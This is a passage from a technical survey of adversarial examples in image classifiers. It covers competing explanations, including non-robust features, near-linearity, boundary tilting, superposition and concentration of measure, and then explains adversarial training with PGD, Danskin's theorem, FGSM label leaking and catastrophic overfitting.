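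To check this interpretation, they applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of adversarial example. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them reverted to the correct label. Bugs are therefore much easier to disrupt than the patterns a network uses to recognise real images.

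The next table shows how often PGD produced likely bugs on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only examples that fooled the attacked network.

| Attacked network | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful examples with JSΔ below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
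| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs were common when the attacker could make only very small changes. At 8/255, nearly all the successful attacks on the ordinary network also affected the copies. These results cover only the adversarial examples that PGD finds, and others may exist within the same budget. PGD keeps raising the network's confidence in the target after the label has changed, so with a larger budget it may go beyond exploiting a bug and alter features that all the copies share.

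The measure also assumes that any perturbation that affects the copies uses features of the data, which is part of what it is meant to test. Networks with the same design and training images could instead share a fault unrelated to how well a pattern predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues accept that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum and that their assumption may fail for some designs and datasets.

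Better evidence for the distinction comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which affects the two kinds of example differently. This method trains a network to have parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of likely bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But altering the features that the copies share still took an average ℓ2 change of 0.38, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained one.

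### Fragile parts of recognisable features

Crawford and colleagues expected bugs to explain why networks trained on rebuilt images are so much weaker than adversarially trained ones. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, they found that fewer than 10% of successful attacks on a network trained on rebuilt images were likely bugs. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them. They attribute this to robust features containing smaller, fragile ones. For example, an image of a whole dog also shows the texture of its nose, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on that texture and ignore the rest.

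Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already found evidence for this. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks would learn only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt with robust networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network trained with random targets should do no better than guessing, and one trained with fixed targets should do worse than guessing.

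Both networks did better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on the rebuilt images, while the one trained with fixed targets scored only slightly above guessing, between 11% and 14%. The effect was clearer on nine groups of ImageNet classes, where guessing gives about 11% and the network trained with fixed targets scored at least 21.8% on every rebuilt test set. These scores are evidence against the idea that all non-robust features are artefacts unrelated to the objects in the pictures. They don't prove that the networks recognised parts of visible objects, because the rebuilt images probably still contain some non-robust features.

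Springer and colleagues also found that slightly robust networks are better sources for transfer attacks. They trained source networks to resist ℓ2 perturbations of different sizes, then used them to craft perturbations of up to 2 against ordinary networks of other designs. Targeted examples rarely transferred from an ordinary source, but they transferred far more often from a source trained to resist perturbations of only 1/16. The researchers suggest that different networks may learn different fragile details of the same object, while most networks share the more robust features. Transfer therefore doesn't depend only on non-robust features, since an attack on a slightly robust network can alter these shared features.

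### Features that depend on the kind of training

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are real features. They argue that a useful feature should help a network however it learns. They tried three training methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal responses to different crops and recolourings of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal responses.

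On CIFAR-10, networks trained on images rebuilt from robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the same training method achieved with ordinary images. With images containing only non-robust features, the worst method kept 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of low-resolution images from 200 ImageNet classes, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy under ordinary supervised training but only 14.1% with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

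However, the experiment is a harsh test, because a method that ignores labels is unlikely to represent a faint pattern when the image plainly shows something else, and recolouring may destroy the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label in ordinary data, whether or not a particular method learns it. So the results don't refute the claim that photographs contain these features, but they do show that the features a network uses depend on how it was trained.

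This also limits transfer. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. In one test, a supervised attack reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 0.8%, while an attack that used the contrastive training objective reduced it only to 70.3%. Simplifying the contrastive attack to resemble a supervised one reduced accuracy to 33.2%, so differences in training method limit transfer to varying degrees.

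For supervised image classifiers, the relabelling experiment provides good evidence that ordinary attacks often alter patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs. Three groups have now run it on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies were 63.3%, 62.0% and 46.8% with random targets, and 43.7%, 33.4% and 21.9% with fixed targets, all well above the 10% expected from guessing. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", is too broad, because Nakkiran's examples fool a network without giving another network anything to learn. Those examples need a different explanation, possibly superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another. No one has shown that training on purely robust features is enough to make a network robust either, since the rebuilt images gave only partial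 protection and probably still contained fragile features.

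## Does the vulnerability come from the networks or from high-dimensional data?

Photographs contain fragile patterns that help to predict the label, but this doesn't explain why networks respond to them so strongly. Some researchers blame the networks, either for behaving too much like linear functions or for squeezing too many features into too few dimensions. Others argue that with high-dimensional data, almost any classifier would misclassify points close to most inputs. The answer matters for defence, because a better design or training method could correct a fault in the networks but could not remove a limit that the data impose.

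### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because engineers design them to be nearly linear. Engineers use ReLU and maxout units, which are made of straight pieces, because gradient descent trains them easily. They also tune networks with curved units, such as sigmoids, to operate mostly where the curve is almost straight. When a network's score for a class is nearly linear, the effects of thousands of small input changes can add up, and the score keeps rising as the input moves away from the training data.

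"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared the maxout network with a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident in a class only near a learned centre. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made the RBF network mislabel 55.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those wrong answers. The maxout network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A stronger attack might have fooled the RBF network more often, since an RBF unit's gradient almost vanishes far from its centre. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and every deep version with enough curvature to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training images.

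The linear account could also explain why different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. If they all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data, they should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for the maxout network on two other models. When both the maxout network and the other model were wrong, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network chose it 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong classes would give about 11%, so even the RBF network, chosen for its nonlinearity, agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is partly linear too, but they accept that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

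They also point out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle keep its output constant around every training image and still give different images different labels. So even on their account, the vulnerability comes from the functions that training finds, since networks can represent more robust ones.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument from many small changes because adding pixels increases the score itself as well as a perturbation's effect on it. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations with an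 ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

Their second example is a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person could not name the class of that image either. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

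The enlarged digits don't affect the √n comparison with random noise, but they show that extra pixels need not bring the boundary closer. Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary is close because real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The data are like points on a flat sheet of paper, and the decision boundary is like a wall that crosses the sheet. The wall can lean until it almost touches the paper and still cross it along the same line. Every point then keeps its label, but points that were far from the wall now have it just above or below them.

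Real data have some thickness in every direction, so leaning changes a few labels. Let s be the data's standard deviation through the thickness of the sheet divided by its standard deviation along the sheet, and let θ be the wall's angle from upright. For normally distributed data, leaning the wall from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) · [ arctan(s · tan θ₂) − arctan(s · tan θ₁) ]

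With s = 0.001, leaning the wall from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels. The distance to the wall from a point in the middle of the sheet's thickness is proportional to cos θ, so the same lean brings the wall 6.3 times closer. At 89° the wall is 57 times closer than at 9°, but only 1.8% of the labels have changed.

Tanay and Griffin distinguish leaning that improves accuracy from leaning that does not. The earlier example of a non-robust feature, with the two numbers x₁ and x₂, shows the useful kind. The most accurate classifier for those data leans 81° away from one that picks the class with the nearer average, and the lean cuts the error rate from about 2.2% to 0.07%. The useless kind comes from overfitting. In their experiments with support vector machines, it appeared when training penalized large weights too little.

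The analysis covers linear classifiers, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy. Building on it, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's lean. If so, attacks on a robust network should change images mostly in directions in which real images vary. The paper reports that these adversarial examples do lie closer to the set of natural images, and closer still when training uses a stronger attack. This fits the conjecture, but a network that had only stopped using fragile patterns would probably give the same result.

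### Many features in too few dimensions

A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features as perpendicular directions, so that reading one is unaffected by the others. It can represent 100 features if the directions overlap, which is called superposition and works as long as few features are active at once. ImageNet classifiers often have to use superposition. For example, ResNet-18, a common network, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

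If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Suppose that 100 features are represented by directions of length 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 0.2 in size. An attacker who can change each activation by 0.05 can directly raise the reading of feature j by only 0.05. Changing the other 99 activations too, each up or down according to the sign of its overlap with feature j, adds interference of about 0.05 × 99 × 0.2, or 0.99. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would nearly cancel, with a typical total of 0.1. The attacker can do the same at every layer.

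Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks vulnerable. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Because the models do not classify anything, Gorton and Lewis searched for the perturbation that most damages the reconstruction, limiting its ℓ2 norm to 10% of the average input's. When features are rarely active, training packs more of them into the same units. Across 30 models, with the share of active features varying from 100% to 10%, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

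They then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. One ordinary model had about twice as much interference as its robust counterpart. The robust models were often harder to attack than their remaining superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition does not fully explain vulnerability even in these experiments. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to exploit than others.

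Nobody can count the true features in a real network, so for ResNet18 Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for superposition, the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, and it should do worse when superposition is greater. The error was lower for adversarially trained ResNet18s than for ordinary ones, and it fell as robustness increased. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features. The network would then have fewer features to represent, and the error would fall even if interference between features had never helped an attacker.

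Changing the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and then measuring robustness could rule this out, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to make that change. They therefore claim that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples, and say only that it might be the main one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task with known true labels. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through m numbers. If wⱼ and wₜ are the directions from which the network reads the scores of the original class j and the target class t, and W is the matrix that compresses the input, then the ℓ2 perturbation that most increases the target's lead is

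δ ∝ Wᵀ (wₜ − wⱼ)

Perturbations found with PGD closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network's score difference, and PGD should follow that gradient whether or not the features overlap.

Varying m and k is a better test. When m equalled k, the network gave each class its own direction, perpendicular to the others. None of the 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. The next table shows the network's accuracy under attack as Stevinson and colleagues added more classes.

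| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole decline, because accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions.

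Results on the same task may explain when attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data led every network to almost the same arrangement. The adversarial bugs of the previous section, which fool one network but not its retrained copies, might therefore exploit interference that depends on the random initialisation, though neither superposition paper tests this.

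Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores in a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. When the layer had two dimensions, overlaps between the class directions predicted an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

But widening the layer did not make the network robust. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, even though the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly unchanged accuracy as evidence that a lack of capacity does not cause the vulnerability. It is also evidence that the vulnerability does not require interference in the last layer. Earlier layers may still have plenty of superposition,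 which the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

### Errors that must lie close to the data

Some theorems attribute the vulnerability to the data. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, any set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to nearly all other points. If a classifier's errors form such a set, most inputs have an error nearby. Ford and colleagues used an inequality of this kind for noisy copies of an image, while the theorems below apply the idea to the data themselves.

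In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points, each spread evenly over one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so the true label could not change. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the attack found an error about 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

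They proved that such closeness is unavoidable for any model with a given error rate. If a share μ of the inner sphere consists of errors, then the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier for Gaussian noise. The errors stay furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost that far. For μ = 1% and n = 500, the limit is 0.10. To double it, a model would have to cut its error rate to about 1.7 in a million. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

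The theorem assumes that the data fill the sphere evenly and that the model makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues showed that a model can escape by making none. They trained a network with squared units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, yet most of its α values were outside that range. When one network was started at a perfect solution and trained as usual, its average loss fell further, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. So the data make small errors dangerous, but whether the network has any errors depends on the model and training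 method.

The sphere results seem to contradict Tanay and Griffin's results on enlarged digits, because dimension mattered for the spheres. The attack found no errors when the same kind of network was trained on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions. The results probably differ because points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, whereas enlarging a digit mostly repeats information already in its pixels. Real images are more like the digits, with most of their variation in relatively few directions.

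For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues tested MNIST with an imaginary set of errors, made by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance to this set was 6.59, while a real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The network's errors therefore did not have to be so close at that error rate. A cut along a direction of low variance contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay 0.084 from the average digit, which is what a leaning boundary would produce.

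Other theorems apply even to classifiers that make no mistakes on clean data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates these from theorems that require such mistakes. Limits that apply to every classifier come from the geometry of the problem. For example, a large enough perturbation budget can turn any image into the same grey rectangle. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, conclude that every classification problem has some limit of this sort, but that it depends on the data, the budget and the norm, so they call the question in their title "ill-posed". They suspect that the limits for complex images are worse than one would intuitively expect, but say that nobody knows the distribution of real images well enough to calculate them.

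The theorems don't rule out a robust classifier when each class occupies a small region. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions. If one class occupies a small patch and the other is spread over the rest, an attacker can move every point in the patch across the boundary with a change of 0.1. But there is a classifier that resists much larger changes if both classes occupy small patches. This second case may be closer to real images, since photographs of cats are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, although that doesn't by itself guarantee that they are far from photographs of dogs.

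### Measuring concentration in real images

Researchers can estimate the limit from a dataset instead of assuming a distribution. For a classifier with an error rate of at least α, the relevant quantity is

h(α, ε) = the smallest possible share of the data within ε of a set E, where E contains at least a share α of the data

No classifier with that error rate can have robust accuracy above 1 − h. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) calls this limit the problem's intrinsic robustness. For example, if α is 5% and every possible E has at least 20% of the data within ε of it, robust accuracy can be at most 80%.

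Nobody can search every possible set, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched a restricted family of sets and proved guarantees for their estimates. In most of the settings they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best models of the time had robust error far above the minimum that concentration required. Concentration could therefore explain only part of those models' failures.

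The restricted search does not undermine this conclusion, because if it missed the best set, the true ceiling on robustness is higher than the estimate and the models fall even further short of it. A stronger objection is that the ceiling concerns only the shape of the errors. A classifier whose errors formed the best set would be robust, but a practical network might be unable to represent it, or training might be unable to find it.

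### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argued that the obstacle might be computation. They constructed a two-class problem for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn one with better than trivial accuracy. Statistical-query algorithms learn from estimated averages over the data rather than individual examples. Much of machine learning fits this description, since gradient descent also works with averages.

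*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened both halves of the result. In the problem it constructs, a robust classifier tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. If a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can learn such a classifier. A pseudo-random generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. A classifier that has the hidden information can easily separate the classes, but a learner that sees only examples cannot recover that information in a reasonable time.

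A problem that nobody can learn is not much like image classification, where networks do well on clean data. But suppose each input also contained one faint number that revealed the label. Ordinary training would then produce an accurate classifier, and an attacker could fool it by reversing the number's sign. To resist the attack, a learner would have to solve the original problem. In the terms of the previous section, the faint number is a non-robust feature, and the only robust features are ones that nobody can learn.

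These results prove that such problems exist, but there is no evidence that classifying photographs is one of them. The concentric spheres are a milder case, in which a robust classifier exists but standard training struggles to find it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on the spheres when the dimension is large, but that a method based on the distances between data points produces a robust classifier. The difficulty therefore came from the training method and not from a limit on all efficient algorithms.

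### Which explanations can be true together

Near-linearity, leaning boundaries and non-robust features are compatible explanations. A nearly linear score lets small changes add up, and training leans the boundary towards fragile patterns because they improve accuracy. The disagreement is over how much of the leaning is useful. If it comes from overfitting, removing it would leave clean accuracy the same or improve it, but if it comes from non-robust features that have no robust substitute, removing it would reduce accuracy.

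Superposition is compatible with all three, but the claim that it is the main cause conflicts with the view that networks fail because they rely on non-robust features. To test which view is right, researchers would have to reduce interference throughout an image network without changing the features it uses. A large gain in robustness would favour superposition, but the features themselves would be the better explanation if robustness barely changed, as when Stevinson and colleagues widened the last layer.

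The strongest claim of inevitability would be that concentration of measure prevents any classifier with a realistic error rate from resisting changes as small as 8/255. Human vision is some evidence against this. People also mislabel some photographs, yet in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues they made few mistakes on images perturbed by up to 16/255. If people resist every change of that size, then the data doesn't make such robustness impossible. But those perturbations were designed to fool networks, and nobody can compute the worst case for a human viewer.

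If training fails to produce a robust classifier, the reason cannot be both that one is computationally hard to find and that none exists. An efficient training method that made a network as robust as people appear to be would refute both explanations for photographs at that perturbation size. Continued failure would not show which explanation is right, since researchers may not have found the right method yet.

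## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training alters images to fool a network while it is learning, and trains it to give them their original labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST in 2013. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. Their network misclassified fewer than 1.2% of unaltered test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% when trained with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw an improvement only when they also made adversarial versions of each layer's outputs and used them to train the layers above.

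FGSM needs only one gradient computation per example, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh examples for every update in 2014. They trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of two losses:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network brought it down to 0.78%. The network was still badly overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence in the adversarial examples it got wrong. Perturbing the hidden layers, which had helped in 2013, did not help here, because the outputs of maxout units have no upper limit and the network made them so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

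### The min-max objective

The mixture trains a network against one particular attack. Mądry and colleagues instead started from what a robust network should achieve, which is a low loss under the worst perturbation that the threat model allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Problems of this form in robust optimisation go back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

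If the maximum loss for an image over all allowed perturbations is below log 2 (about 0.69), the classifier gives the correct class more than half of the confidence under every one of them, so none of them can change the label. But projected gradient descent (PGD) can miss the maximum, so a low loss on PGD examples doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

The training loop alternates between the two problems:

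1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Run PGD on each image with the parameters fixed. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2/255. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, they took 40 steps of 0.01.
4. Compute the parameter gradient of the loss at the altered images, treating the perturbations as constants.
5. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient.
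6. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch.

The network trains only on altered images. One random start per image is enough in each pass through the data, because the image gets a new start in the next pass.

### Why the attacker's reaction can be ignored

The fourth step seems wrong because it treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though that perturbation depends on the parameters being updated. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed this issue with FGSM, which uses the sign function. That function's derivative is either zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change when the parameters do.

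A result called Danskin's theorem says that the response doesn't matter if the attack is exact. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an image can produce, and δ* for the perturbation that produces it. Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in θ with a gradient that varies continuously with θ and δ, and that δ* is unique. Then

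∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to θ and the right-hand side holds δ* fixed. The earlier classifier with weights (2, −1) is a simple case. Its worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which depends only on the signs of the weights, so a small change to the weights leaves it where it was. In a deep network, δ* can move, but near a smooth maximum a small move in δ barely changes the loss.

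These conditions don't fully hold in practice. ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some points, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima instead of the global one. They address this by treating each local maximum as the worst point within a smaller region of the norm ball. The update then reduces the highest loss in that region but might raise it elsewhere in the ball.

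Perturbations can also tie for the highest loss. If one weight of a linear classifier is exactly zero, for example, every change to the corresponding input gives the same loss, so δ* is not unique. A step against the gradient at one of the tied perturbations may not lower the maximum loss, although Mądry and colleagues state that it does. Suppose two perturbations tie, and raising a parameter increases the loss for one and reduces it for the other. Changing that parameter in either direction then increases one of the two losses, so the maximum rises.

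When networks were trained on PGD examples in experiments, the loss on those examples fell steadily throughout training. This is good evidence that the updates work against the attack used in training, but weaker evidence of robustness, because training on one-step examples can also lower the loss on those examples while leaving the network with no resistance to PGD.

### The linear case

The inner maximum has an exact formula for a logistic classifier. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), where wᵀx is the weighted sum of the inputs. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can reduce y(wᵀx + b) by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

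log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)))

Differentiating this gives the training update at learning rate η:

w ← w + ηp · (y·x − ε · sign(w))

b ← b + ηp · y

Here p is the confidence in the wrong class under attack. The term in x moves the weights towards classifying this input correctly, and the term in ε moves every weight towards zero by the same amount.

For the two-input example, with x = (0.3, 0.4), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, one update at a learning rate of 1 goes as follows:

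1. The attack moves the input to (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.10 and p is 0.525.
2. The term in x adds 0.525 × (0.3, 0.4), or about (0.158, 0.210), to the weights.
3. The term in ε moves each weight 0.0525 towards zero.
4. The weights become about (2.105, −0.738) and the bias becomes 0.525.
5. The score of the unaltered input is now 0.86. The attacker can subtract 0.1 × (2.105 + 0.738), or 0.28, which leaves a worst-case score of 0.58.

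The classifier now labels this input correctly under every allowed change. An ordinary update on the unaltered input would have raised the worst-case score to 0.47. Most of the improvement in both cases comes from the change to the bias, which makes class +1 more likely for every input and so makes inputs of class −1 easier to attack. With equal numbers of inputs from both classes, the changes to the bias would largely cancel and the changes to the weights would matter more.

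The pull towards zero resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay pulls equally hard whatever the worst-case score is, but adversarial training adds the penalty inside the logarithm, so its pull is proportional to p. The pull is at half its full strength when the worst-case score is 0 and at less than 1% when the score is 5.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore consider weight decay the more pessimistic method. It overestimates the attacker's power even more in networks with many classes and layers, because no single perturbation can be the worst one for every set of weights. Their maxout network trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. But when they applied ℓ1 weight decay to its first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 kept its training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

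The pull fades only if the classifier can become confident under attack. If the classifier is too simple to do so, p stays large, and adversarial training makes it fit the data even worse.

### Small networks give up

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained against PGD with ε = 0.3 learned to put every digit in the same class, even though ordinary training made the same networks accurate classifiers.

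A network that gives all ten classes equal confidence on every image has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can change it. If a network is too small to bring its average worst-case loss below 2.3, it can do no better than to ignore the image. Larger networks reached a lower loss on PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, which must go around a whole box of permitted changes at each image instead of passing between single points.

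On CIFAR-10, increasing the network's size was not enough to make it robust. Making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The results on MNIST were much better. The main network had layers of 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it labelled 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly but only 6.4% of those altered by FGSM. The next table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained version at ε = 0.3.

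| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps from one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% |
| The same 100-step attack, computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

The network was small enough to inspect. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. When a ReLU follows such a filter, the output is zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, an attacker who raised a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3 would not change the output.

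Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. The thresholds probably also depend heavily on MNIST's images being nearly black and white. A photograph has a full range of brightness, so there is no obvious place to put a threshold.

### False robustness from one-step training

PGD training needs several extra gradient computations for every update, so researchers kept returning to FGSM. The CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD. The wide network was more accurate on FGSM examples (95.1%) than on unaltered images (90.3%), apparently because the attack made the images easier to classify.

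Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen the same reversal on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to use. That cannot be the full explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct labels. It found that a step in the attack's direction could slightly reduce the loss instead of increasing it.

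This can happen when an FGSM step jumps over a narrow region of errors, as in the earlier example with the score |x − 0.5| − 0.02. Training on FGSM examples favours a loss that bends in this way. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that one-step training has a degenerate solution, in which the objective is at its minimum but a linear function no longer approximates the network's loss reliably. This is a form of gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the gradients that attacks use without making the network robust.

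During FGSM training, a network can gain robustness for part of the run and then suddenly drop to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Stopping training as soon as accuracy under PGD collapses on a small batch of training images saves some of the robustness. In one run this gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended so early.

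### Random starts

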